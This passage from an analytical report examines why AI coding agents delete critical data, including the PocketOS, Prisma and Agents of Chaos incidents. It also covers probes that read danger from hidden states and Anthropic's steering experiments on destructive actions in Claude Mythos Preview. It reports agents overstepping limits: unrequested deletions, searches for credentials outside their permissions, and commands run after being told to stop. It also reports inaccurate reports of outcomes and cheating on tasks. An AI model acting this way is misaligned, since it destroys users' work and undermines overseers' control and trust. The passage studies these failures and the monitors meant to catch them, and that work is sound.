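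The model may also have wrongly believed that the deletion could be undone, though nothing in the record shows that it did. At the time, users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that the 48-hour window in the documentation applied only to the dashboard. A model that had learned about the window but not the exception would have expected to be able to undo the deletion.

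There is also some evidence that the agent gave too little weight to what the deletion could destroy. Even a staging volume can hold work that somebody needs, and the agent deleted the volume without asking, using a token it had found in an unrelated file.

### A test database, a stray backup and a mail account

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website, with permission to run commands and fix problems. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retold the developer's Reddit post. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through saved changes called migrations. It ran `migrate diff`, which compares two versions of the structure and can use a shadow database, a disposable one that Prisma wipes and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent gave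 the command the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews, and started rebuilding them from an outdated set of migrations. Two tables missing from that set disappeared completely. Backups restored only part of the data, though the developer could get most of the rest from other sources.

Antipov wrote in the headline that the agent confused the production database with a test one. But the agent may have known that the database was live and not known that this option would wipe it, especially since "diff" sounds like a comparison that changes nothing. If so, even a perfect representation of how critical the database was would not have prevented the loss. None of the four kinds covers this mistake, because in each of them the agent knows it is deleting something.

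A case from August supports misidentification more clearly. A developer asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup, and the agent deleted the developer's whole profile folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* suggests that the confusion came from the computer's two ways of writing a folder's address. Windows writes `C:\Users\`, while the shell the agent was using writes `/c/Users/`. The agent apparently mistook the folder at the second address for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and deleted it.

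A misplaced extra backup is usually safe to delete, so the model may have been right that the folder it meant to delete wasn't critical, and wrong only about which folder that was. It would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake if it had listed the folder's contents first. This account also rests on one Reddit post, and the explanation about addresses is a reconstruction.

A model can also misidentify a component because the information it receives is wrong. Fortune (2026) described how Claude Code erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website, including a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation did not correctly distinguish real resources from duplicates to clean up. A model that reasoned perfectly from that information could still have deleted the site.

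The last case comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. One agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with publicly available weights. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner asked it to keep a secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it explored alternatives and offered to reset the whole email account on its machine, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, Ash checked again, she approved again, and Ash ran the reset.

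The reset wiped the mail setup on Ash's machine, and the owner had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the owner could still see the email in the mailbox at Proton, the email provider.

According to Shapira and colleagues, the agent "lacks an understanding of structural dependencies" and failed to realize that its owner would also lose the use of the mail setup. The word "nuclear" and the repeated check are some evidence against this, since they suggest that the model represented the reset as drastic before it acted. But people call almost any full reset the nuclear option, so the word may be only a stock phrase.

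Ash's other mistake is better evidence for their view. The mail setup on Ash's machine depended on the mailbox at Proton, but Ash acted as if the mailbox depended on the setup. Wiping the setup could stop Ash from reading email, but it couldn't remove an email from Proton.

Too little weight is also a possible explanation, because Ash may have known that its owner would lose the mail setup and cared more about the secret. A reset that worked would have been worth it if F measures whether the secret stays hidden, but the loss was total if F measures whether the mail setup works. Ash did pause and ask, but it asked the person who wanted the email gone instead of its owner. The record doesn't contain enough evidence to choose between unknown dependents and too little weight, and Shapira and colleagues explicitly make no claims about the model's internal representations.

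### What an apology can show

Agents often apologize after deletions like these. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that Claude Code apologized after deleting 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Another agent deleted a law professor's syllabus and lecture notes and then blamed its own carelessness, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

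Such apologies are weak evidence of what the agent knew when it acted. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quoted the PocketOS confession and concluded that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong, putting the verb in quotation marks. But when the agent wrote the confession, its context already contained the command, the rules and a question from Crane about why it had deleted the data. A model that had taken no part in the task could read the same text and write much the same confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and adds that agents can be sycophantic, which would favor an apologetic answer.

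Suppose we initially think it equally likely that the model did or didn't represent the volume as critical before the deletion, and that the chance of such a confession is 95% if it did and 90% if it didn't. Reading the confession then raises the probability that the model had represented the volume as critical from 50% to 51%.

People could check some of the confession's claims against a log of the agent's commands, which would show whether it looked up the volume's ID or opened Railway's documentation. The log would not show whether the agent "guessed", because that is a claim about what it believed. Even if we accept the whole confession, it supports two different explanations of the deletion. The guess that only staging would be affected suggests that the agent misidentified what it was deleting. Calling the deletion the most destructive action possible suggests that the agent knew the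 danger and gave it too little weight, though this statement could also reflect general knowledge about databases that played no part in the decision.

Some of the other explanations were wrong, or probably wrong. The agent that deleted the profile folder wrote "Sorry, typo", but if the reconstruction is right, it typed the address it meant to. Ash's report was wrong about the outcome, probably because nothing in Ash's context showed that the email was still at Proton.

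The July agent's report is a little more informative. Abdelwahab had written that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, but this one stopped, checked for damage and, without being asked, told the developer what it had done. Its behavior suggests that the model treats a lost database as serious once it has evidence of the loss, which makes a general indifference to such losses less likely. But it doesn't show whether the model mistook the database for a disposable one when it ran the command.

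### Logs, replays and hidden states

The most useful record would be everything the agent received and wrote before the deletion, including its instructions, the output of every command and any written reasoning. At PocketOS, this would show where the agent got the volume's ID. If the ID was labelled "production" in the output, the agent had the information it needed to identify the volume. If it then called the volume a staging volume in its reasoning, misidentification would be the most likely explanation.

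With the full record, the model's developer could also replay the session many times from just before the deletion, changing one fact at a time:

- Add a label showing that the volume belongs to production. If the deletions stop, the agent had probably misidentified it.
- Add a list of the services that use the volume. If that stops them, it probably hadn't known what depended on it.
- Add a line saying that deletions through the API are permanent. If that stops them, it had probably counted on being able to undo the deletion.

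If the agent still deletes the volume when shown all three facts, the best explanation is that it gives them too little weight. The tests overlap somewhat, because the word "production" also implies that customers depend on the volume. Any added warning might also make the model more careful, so some replays should include an equally alarming sentence about something irrelevant.

Probing the model's hidden states just before the command could help separate these explanations without changing the text. The probes could test whether those states represent the volume as live, as needed by other services and as recoverable. Researchers would have to train the probes on other sessions and compare them with control baselines. Anthropic has studied one of its own models' activations just before destructive actions.

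A hidden state depends only on the model's weights and the text so far, so anyone who has both can recompute it later, apart from small rounding differences, even if nobody saved it at the time. For the Claude incidents, researchers would need Anthropic's weights and the exact text that the model received. Ash's case is more accessible to outsiders because Kimi K2.5's weights are public and Shapira and colleagues published the chat logs. Researchers would also need Ash's instruction files and the output of its commands, which were part of its context.

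### Why the incidents give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful deletions divided by the number of chances to make one. Incident reports cover an unknown share of the harmful deletions and don't record the number of chances. People post on Reddit when an agent destroys their files, but rarely when it asks before deleting something. Ten harmful deletions would be a rate of one in a thousand if agents had 10,000 chances, and one in a million if they had 10 million. Counting reports could also count the same deletion more than once. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the July deletion.

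Crane's post lists earlier incidents with Cursor, including one in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. The list shows that PocketOS wasn't the only customer with a problem, but not how common such problems are. We also can't use these incidents to compare models. Claude was involved in every incident in this section except Ash's, but it is a popular choice for coding, so it has had many chances to delete things.

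Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates, since a single example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. Researchers can measure a rate with controlled deletion tasks because they know how many chances each agent had. Replaying the PocketOS session a thousand times would also give a rate, but only for an agent in that exact situation.

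## Physical danger read from a planner's hidden states

One of the better-controlled attempts to find a danger signal in a model's hidden states concerns household robots. Many robots use a language model as a planner, which turns an instruction into a list of steps. An instruction that sounds harmless can still lead to an injury. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table follows the instruction, but the child can reach it. Shutting the knife in a drawer avoids the problem.

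PRISM, a probe published in July 2026, tests whether a language model's hidden states separate dangerous household instructions from safe ones. Here, danger means harm to people or property, such as fires, cuts and broken objects. Danger differs from criticality, but both depend on consequences that an instruction may not mention.

### One layer and one threshold

PRISM runs an instruction through the model once and takes the hidden state h of the last token at a single layer. It then computes

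p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If p is at least 0.5, PRISM classifies the instruction as dangerous. Training includes a penalty on large weights, because the state contains thousands of numbers and the main dataset only 600 instructions.

The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and two small models, Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. For each model they used the layer with the best cross-validated accuracy, which was always between half and three quarters of the way through the network. The models only read the instructions and didn't control a robot, write a plan or receive a camera image.

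Most of the instructions came from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for simulated household robots. PRISM used the benchmark's 600 detailed tasks, 300 hazardous ("Break the Vase") and 300 safe. When Yin and colleagues tested nine agent designs running on GPT-4, the most cautious refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks.

PRISM's developers tested whether harmful text and physical danger give separate signals. They used a list of 25 keywords to split the hazardous tasks into 113 involving harmful text and 187 involving physical danger, then trained a separate probe to distinguish each group from safe tasks. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two probes' directions were about 76° apart. Random splits of the hazardous tasks gave angles that averaged 60° and rarely differed from that by more than a few degrees. The harmful-text probe detected 89% of the tasks in its own group but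 only 20% of the physical dangers.

The hidden states of the two groups clearly differ, but the keyword rule sorted the groups by their words. Random groups have about the same mix of words as each other, so vocabulary alone could explain why the angle is larger between the keyword groups.

### What word counts can already do

The researchers compared PRISM with a language-model judge (the same model answering "SAFE" or "UNSAFE") and with a classifier that uses only word counts. The ranges cover the four sizes of Qwen2.5.

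| | PRISM | Judge | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text caught | 93.8–97.3% | 98.2–100% | 94.7% |
| Physical dangers caught | 79.1–82.4% | 84.5–95.7% | 70.1% |
| Safe tasks wrongly flagged | 11.7–13.7% | 24.7–39.0% | 19.7% |

PRISM's overall accuracy was 86.2–87.7%. It raised far fewer false alarms than the judges but missed more physical dangers, so part of the difference comes from their different thresholds for raising an alarm. With the 3-billion-parameter model, when PRISM's threshold was lowered until it raised as many false alarms as the judge, it caught 91.4% of the physical dangers and the judge caught 86.6%, but this difference was not statistically significant. PRISM had also trained on labeled tasks from the same benchmark, while the judge had received no examples.

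The word-count result is a bigger problem for the claim that these models represent danger. Word counts alone reached 79.8% accuracy, only six to eight points below PRISM.

Probes that learn vocabulary can fail on new text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that detected malicious requests with over 98% accuracy. They then replaced the harmful content with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these edited requests as harmless. They also flagged 40–80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A coding agent would often set off such a probe, because "kill", "drop" and "destroy" are ordinary commands.

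### When danger depends on the place

PRISM's developers therefore built a second test in which neither the object nor the place alone shows whether an instruction is dangerous. They listed properties of 48 household objects and 38 places, and labeled a pair dangerous only if a property of the object and a property of the place together cause harm, such as a fire, a burst container or electrical damage. Every object and every place appears in both safe and dangerous pairs. They used the 650 pairs in six sentence patterns with eight possible endings to produce 10,000 instructions, about half of them dangerous.

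A small example shows how this works. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, compare a robot putting a power bank (a portable battery) on a tray with one putting it on a stovetop. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EmbGuard*, use the case of a robot watering a plant above a power strip. Combining the two ideas gives four cases:

| | On the stovetop | On a power strip |
|---|---|---|
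| Power bank | Dangerous: the battery can catch fire | Safe |
| Pan of water | Safe | Dangerous: spilled water can cause a short circuit |

As in the two-database test, a classifier that uses only word counts gets an AUC of exactly 0.5 on these four cases. On the researchers' full dataset, a word-count classifier got 0.497.

The probe's AUC was 0.905 at layer 25. A probe on the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with the others, scored 0.500. This control may be less informative than it looks if it uses only the last token, as PRISM does, because the sentence endings are the same for both labels.

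However, another control showed that much of this score could be memorization. The researchers reassigned the labels among the pairs without regard to physics, kept the same balance of labels, and trained the probe again. It still scored 0.735. Each pair appears in about 15 sentences, so if the sentences are divided at random between training and test, the probe can learn the label for "power bank, stovetop" from the training sentences and repeat it on the test sentences.

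They then kept all the sentences about a pair on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe was tested only on pairs it had not trained on.

| AUC | Sentences split at random | Whole pairs held out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, real labels | 0.905 | 0.718 |
| Probe, physics-free labels | 0.735 | 0.398 |
| Word counts, real labels | 0.497 | 0.254 |

Scores can fall far below 0.5 because the design is balanced. Suppose the held-out pair is the power bank on the stovetop. In the three remaining cases, the power bank appears only in a safe one, and so does the stovetop. A word-count classifier would therefore rate the held-out pair as very safe when it is dangerous. The effect is weaker with hundreds of pairs but still lowers scores, so 0.398 is a better estimate of chance here than 0.5.

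This makes 0.718 better evidence than 0.905. Memorized pairs can't help the probe, and the gap between the scores for real and meaningless labels grew from 0.17 to 0.32. Both probes read the same hidden states by the same method, so those states must organize the pairs in a way that partly matches the physics.

It is less clear whether the hidden states represent danger as such. A held-out pair can closely resemble pairs in the training data. If the probe has learned that a phone on a stovetop is dangerous, it may give the right answer for a power bank just because the two hidden states are similar. The physics-free control doesn't rule this out, since its labels ignore such similarities. A stricter test would train the probe on fires and cuts and test it on poisonings. The researchers also chose layer 25 using the random split, so 0.718 may be somewhat too high.

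On a fixed sample of 2,000 instructions, the probe wrongly flagged 35% of the safe ones and missed 31% of the dangerous ones, which is too many errors for a robot to rely on the probe alone. Qwen2.5 judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters missed only 3–13% of the dangerous instructions but flagged 71–89% of the safe ones. Some of those false alarms may be due to errors in the labels, which come from a handwritten table of physical mechanisms. For example, putting a power bank on a power strip is labeled safe, but many people would object to it. The researchers report no completed check of the labels by independent annotators.

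### Probes on whole agent runs

A single instruction often isn't enough to judge what an agent does. The command that deleted PocketOS's database would have been much less harmful with a different volume ID. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained probes on trajectories, which are records of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results. Their system, TACIT, feeds each trajectory to a frozen language model and classifies it from the model's hidden states.

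They used 9,487 trajectories from six benchmarks: R-Judge, TraceSafe, ATBench, ASSEBench, OpenAgentSafety and AgentDojo. They compared TACIT with guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The scores below are macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories), averaged over the six benchmarks. In the last column, TACIT had no training data from the benchmark it was tested on.

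| System | Trained on all six | Tested benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT, linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers of Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B, a guard for agents | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |

(The guard models had the same training in both columns. Their scores differ slightly because the second column covers more trajectories.)

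TACIT's large lead in the first column comes mostly from training on the same benchmarks, with the same rules for what counts as unsafe. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the linear probe was only slightly better than AgentDoG, and with Llama-3.1-8B in place of Qwen3-4B it was worse, at 58.3. When Jiao and Anderson retrained all of Qwen3-4B on the same data, it scored about 84, between the two versions of TACIT. The probes are good classifiers that need little compute, but reading hidden states explains only a small part of their advantage over the guard models.

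A more controlled experiment in the same paper used 180 pairs of trajectories. Within each pair, the messages and the final tool call were identical, and only the description of the called tool differed. In one example, an agent logs in to Twitter. The safe version describes the tool's two inputs as `username` and `password`, while the unsafe version calls them `u` and `p` without explaining them, so the agent could confuse the password with the username.

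The guard models' own outputs ranked the unsafe version higher no more often than chance, but a direction in the hidden states of general-purpose models ranked it higher in 98% of pairs. The rate fell to 54% in Qwen3-4B when Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, so the direction doesn't just detect a badly described tool somewhere in the text. The direction was also nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful content, which supports PRISM's finding of two signals without relying on keywords.

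These hidden states connect a tool call with that tool's description. This information is useful to an agent, but it is closer to dependency than to criticality. Nobody reran the agents after the edits, so "unsafe" here means only that the tool's description had become ambiguous.

TACIT also reads the hidden states of its own model, not those of the agents, which in OpenAgentSafety included GPT-4o and o3-mini. So even a perfect score would show only that a second model can find the danger in the finished record. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) comes closer with a probe that reads the agent's hidden states before each tool call and rates the next action as low, medium or high risk. But such a probe can also learn the wrong thing. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) found that a probe could detect perfectly whether an attacker had planted instructions in what an agent read, yet barely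 predict whether the agent would follow them.

### Dangerous is not the same as critical

An action can be dangerous without threatening anything critical, and the reverse is also possible. Carrying a pot of boiling water to the sink is dangerous, but nothing stops working if the water is lost. Unplugging a freezer is physically harmless, but it could ruin a clinic's only supply of vaccines. A probe trained on fires and cuts might flag carrying the water and miss unplugging the freezer.

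Some of the data includes losses. SafeAgentBench covers property damage, and HazardArena treats throwing away a wallet as a hazard and throwing away trash as safe, although the robot makes the same movement. But a model could get these cases right just by learning that wallets usually matter and trash usually doesn't. To test criticality, the benchmark would need cases where that pattern fails, such as a wallet that its owner has replaced and a scrap of paper with the only copy of a password.

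Deletions are also rare in the trajectory data. The categories that Jiao and Anderson group as destructive or irreversible operations account for at most 113 labeled trajectories out of 3,996 unsafe ones across the six benchmarks. TACIT could therefore misclassify all of them and still score well.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) contains test cases much closer to criticality. It takes recorded agent sessions and changes one property at a time, including how many people or systems depend on the affected component and whether the action can be undone. For example, the agent might edit a personal draft in one version and an email template that the whole company uses in the other. The paper tests only what models write and do, but the same cases would be useful for testing a probe. If a danger probe's score rose when only the number of dependents increased, the probe would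 be responding to something like criticality.

### Danger signals and actions

Language models often recognize a danger when asked about it. In *CAPSafe* (2026), Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues gave nine models descriptions of a household and asked whether a single action was safe, such as turning on a microwave with a metal spoon inside. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96.4% of the unsafe actions and Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2%. When the models had to plan a whole household task, Gemini completed 78.2% of the tasks safely, and every other model completed fewer than 65% safely.

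The large apparent gap between recognizing danger and avoiding it may arise partly because a long plan has more chances to go wrong. Each scene contained 12 potential hazards on average. A model that handled each one correctly 96.4% of the time, independently, would get through all 12 about 64% of the time. The same calculation with Gemini's recognition rate gives about 91%, so its result is harder to explain this way.

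Zhang and colleagues separated planning from danger avoidance more directly by measuring how often a model avoids danger whether or not its plan works. Across 18 open models, the share of tasks for which a model produced a workable plan rose steeply with size, ranging from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share in which it avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%. The best planner they tested failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for 28.3%.

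None of these tests measured hidden states. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) measured both hidden states and actions in three robot models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They showed the models about 1,500 videos of household accidents and compared how much the hidden states changed from frame to frame with the changes in calm frames. The changes became more unusual around the moment the harm became visible, more so in the parts of the models that process images and language than in the part that generates movements.

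Accidents involve a lot of motion. After Vo and Phung controlled for movement and changes in appearance, only about a third of the difference in the model's vision and language parts remained. An unusual hidden state also doesn't show that the model recognized a danger.

The models' first movements were mostly towards the danger, although in one of the two sets of videos, one model moved towards it, away from it and sideways about equally often. The models were always instructed to complete the household task, and accidents often happen where the task is. Without the same measurement on calm frames, we can't tell whether the danger changed the movement at all.

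HazardArena includes that kind of comparison, though only for behavior. Chen and colleagues trained four robot models only on safe tasks, then tested them on pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that need the same movements. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

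## Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Reading a danger signal from a model's hidden states doesn't show whether the signal affects what the model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test of this. Anthropic read the hidden states of a coding agent that was about to do something destructive, then changed them. The company released Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. By almost every measure it was the best-behaved model Anthropic had trained, though early versions sometimes did serious damage while trying to finish a task.

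### Stopping a session just before the damage

The researchers started from real sessions in which employees used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They looked for actions that were hard or impossible to reverse and that the user had forbidden or not adequately authorized. The agent sometimes deleted files nobody had asked it to delete, overwrote another developer's work, or changed a production database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

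They cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there repeatedly. A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can act differently each time. The share of continuations that include a destructive action estimates how likely the model was to take one at that point.

Then they did the same while steering the model at every token, sometimes in several layers at once. Positive steering added a direction, to strengthen what it represents, and negative steering subtracted it. The text before the cut stayed the same, so any consistent change in behavior must come from the steering. The replays proposed for the PocketOS deletion would instead change a fact in the text and leave the model unchanged.

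The directions came from three sources:

- Features from a sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
- Emotion vectors, which compare hidden states on stories about characters who feel different emotions.
- Persona vectors, which compare hidden states when prompts tell the model to act with different personalities.

These experiments used earlier versions of Mythos Preview, in which destructive actions were more common. Anthropic believes they are much rarer and less severe in the final version.

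### Risk features while the model goes ahead

When the model did something transgressive, features related to unsafe or rule-breaking actions were often active. In one session, the agent lacked login details it needed. It told the user, who objected that it had managed the task before. The agent then searched for credentials in places it had no permission to use. A feature for security risks became active when this search began and grew stronger as it became more intrusive. Another feature, labeled "unsafe and risky code", was active on and off and peaked when the agent suggested its most drastic step.

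Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe a single hidden state in words. Its descriptions included the word "risky". The researchers concluded that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe or out of bounds, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as explicitly wrong.

Features related to the goal were also active. One responded to trying again after a failure and another to fallback methods. A third, which responds to phrases such as "jackpot", became more active as the agent made progress. The researchers speculate that the model's drive to do what the user wanted outweighed its assessment of the risk. Of the four kinds of failure described earlier, this would be giving the risk too little weight. But a model could also represent the goal and the risk without weighing one against the other, and these features would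 still be active.

It would also help to know how often the risk features are active when nothing goes wrong. An agent that repairs a security hole has to read a lot of unsafe code, which might activate these features. When Anthropic used similar features to monitor the model's training, they often became active just because the model was reading about a topic or writing fiction about it. Anthropic had to filter out those cases before looking for bad behavior.

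### Calm models deliberate less

Mythos Preview can write out its reasoning in a thinking block before it acts. The researchers found that it was generally less likely to do something destructive when it did this, seemingly because deliberation made the risks more salient. They then steered the model with a large set of directions and found three groups that reliably changed its behavior:

| Steering towards | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
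|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

The researchers hadn't fully expected the effect of the emotion vectors. They compare it to how people in a bad mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. On this view, positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think. This doesn't require the model to feel anything, since the vectors come from stories about characters. A "relaxed" vector may also capture other things relaxed scenes share, such as a lack of threats.

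Steering with calm and frustration had opposite effects, so the change in behavior probably didn't come just from disrupting the model's computation. If any large enough push made the model more careful, both should have done so. Random directions of the same strength would still be a useful control.

The published effect is the rate of destructive actions with positive steering minus the rate with negative steering. Suppose the model acts destructively in 30% of continuations when steered towards calm and in 20% when steered away from it. The difference is 10 points whatever the unsteered rate is. If the unsteered rate is 20%, adding calm makes the model more destructive and removing it has no effect. If it is 30%, removing calm makes the model safer and adding it has no effect. Someone trying to make an agent safer would therefore need to know the unsteered rate.

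It is also unclear how much of the effect goes through deliberation. Let d be the share of continuations in which the model deliberates, a the destructive rate when it does, and b the rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is

d × a + (1 − d) × b

With made-up values of a = 10% and b = 40%, reducing d from 60% to 40% raises the overall rate from 22% to 28%. If steering raised it to 35%, the other 7 points would have to come from changes in a or b, for example because the model deliberated but took the risks less seriously. Anthropic reports the effects on deliberation and on destructive actions, but doesn't separate these contributions. The researchers could do so by forcing the model to start with a thinking block and then steering it. If steering toward calm still made it more destructive, the effect wouldn't depend only on whether the model deliberates.

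The same pattern appeared in ordinary sessions, without steering. Just before destructive actions, the positive emotion vectors were more active on average, and the negative emotion and careful persona vectors were less active. The steering experiment alone could not show this, because steering can push a model into states it would rarely reach by itself.

However, the comparison group consisted of similar sessions in which the model's next step was harmless and began with deliberation. The groups therefore differed in both harm and deliberation, and the vectors may only predict whether the model deliberates. A third group, of harmless commands that the model ran without deliberating, would help separate these two explanations. If the calm vectors were just as active before those commands, they would be a sign that the model is about to act, whether or not the action is destructive.

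### One risk feature, two opposite effects

The researchers steered the model with the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the session where the agent searched for credentials. Both strengthening and weakening the feature reduced the search, but for different reasons. With the feature weakened, the model didn't consider the risky approach and worked on the task by ordinary means. Moderate strengthening often made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse to continue. These refusals appeared well before the steering was strong enough to make the model's writing incoherent.

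In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature made the bad action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. The researchers think this happens because the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and a negative connotation. Strengthening it slightly mainly evokes the idea, while strengthening it more also triggers refusal.

Some made-up numbers show how this can produce both patterns. Suppose the model acts if the risky idea comes up and it doesn't refuse:

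| Feature | Idea comes up | Refuses if it does | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Unsteered | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Moderately strengthened | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Strongly strengthened | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

In this example, the risk is highest in the third row. If the idea is already that strong in a session before any steering, steering in either direction makes the action less likely, as happened in the credential session. If the idea starts out weaker, moderate steering toward it makes the action more likely at first.

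In the table, the model takes destructive actions about as rarely when the feature is very weak as when it is very strong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a feature to detect or prevent these actions, because their likelihood doesn't simply rise with the feature's strength. A developer who amplified the feature to make an agent safer could also make it more dangerous in some sessions, and would have to test many kinds of session to find out.

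As further evidence for the negative connotation, the researchers compared the feature's direction with their emotion vectors. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and agitated, and the top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Even those three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, which makes them nearly perpendicular to it (about 83°). The overlap is probably real, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have a similarity of 0.01 or 0.02. But steering with the feature adds only 13% as much in the "hateful" direction as steering with "hateful" itself at the same strength, so the refusals are unlikely to be just the negative-emotion effect in another form.

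### Before and after post-training

Anthropic's post-training turns a pretrained model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. To test whether this training taught Claude Mythos Preview to be destructive, the researchers took transcripts in which post-trained versions had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehavior, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them.

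The final model took destructive actions modestly less often than the pretrained one, but it cheated on tasks more often and was more overeager, meaning it did more than the user wanted. Post-training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to exceed its instructions but not more likely to destroy things.

The choice of transcripts probably biases the comparison against the final model and makes post-training look worse than it was. The transcripts all come from points where a post-trained version had misbehaved, and Anthropic later found that models are more destructive when they continue transcripts they produced themselves. The fall in destructive actions is therefore more convincing than the rise in overeagerness.

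The pretrained model is also an odd comparison. It continues a document in whatever way seems likely, so if a transcript has been heading towards a deletion, the model is likely to write one next. The researchers point out that the text before the cut may already be subtly misaligned, and that it is hard to define how a pretrained model would naturally behave as an agent.

The emotion vectors were mostly about as active before post-training as after it, while the persona vectors for rigor became more active. This fits the idea that post-training taught the model to think before acting. But the researchers had trouble tracing changes in behavior to particular features, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different stages of training. The "unsafe and risky code" feature may therefore not do the same thing in the final model, let alone in its successors.

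In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands from a bad behavior worked better. The researchers found examples in which something very similar had been directly rewarded. Some misbehavior may therefore be a specific habit. An agent that has learned to run a certain command when stuck may run it regardless of what the command would destroy.

### Labels, readouts and a developer's own model

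The interpretation of these results depends on labels that people chose. "Unsafe and risky code" is a reasonable name if the feature responds mostly to such code, but steering it also affects refusals, which the name doesn't suggest. Similarly, "paranoia" sounds like a mood, but a paranoid character in a story looks for hidden threats. If that vector makes an agent careful, it may do so by making the model watch for danger. The steering effect is real under either description, but the description changes how we explain the effect and what we predict in new situations.

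The activation verbalizer has a different weakness. It is a language model, so it can write fluent descriptions that include made-up details, as Anthropic warns. Anthropic's researchers consider a concept well supported if the descriptions mention it consistently, especially across several tokens. This check helps against random inventions but not systematic ones. A hidden state from the middle of a risky session contains a lot of information about that session, so a verbalizer could infer that the actions are risky even if the model itself never did.

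Anthropic used a related method on its next major model, released in June 2026 in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for these models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. In the detailed section, it wrote more cautiously that the readouts alone show the model "internally associating its situation with the verbalized concepts", which doesn't establish that the model reasons about those concepts or acts on them. This more cautious interpretation also fits the April results, except where steering affected behavior.

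Anthropic was studying its own product, and it chose the sessions, the features and the examples to publish. It also had language models judge whether an action was destructive. Some of the results are unflattering, though, and a company trying only to look good could have left them out. Nobody else could have done this study, because it required the model's weights, unreleased versions of the model and private coding sessions. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5 before release, but it tested whether the model would undermine safety research, and it relied on the model's outputs. Outside researchers could repeat Anthropic's design on a model with public weights. They would have to find or create their own destructive sessions, but other people could then check every step.

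### Risky, forbidden or critical

None of these features has been shown to track criticality. Anthropic collected actions that were unauthorized and hard to reverse, but an action can be both without destroying anything the system needs. Permanently deleting an old log file can't be undone, for instance, but the system may run just as well without it. Another of Anthropic's examples, posting private login details in public, removes no component and leaves the system running as before.

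Suppose an agent deletes a database:

| | Another server has a copy | No copy exists |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for the deletion | Allowed, no loss | Allowed, total loss |
| The user didn't ask for it | Forbidden, no loss | Forbidden, total loss |

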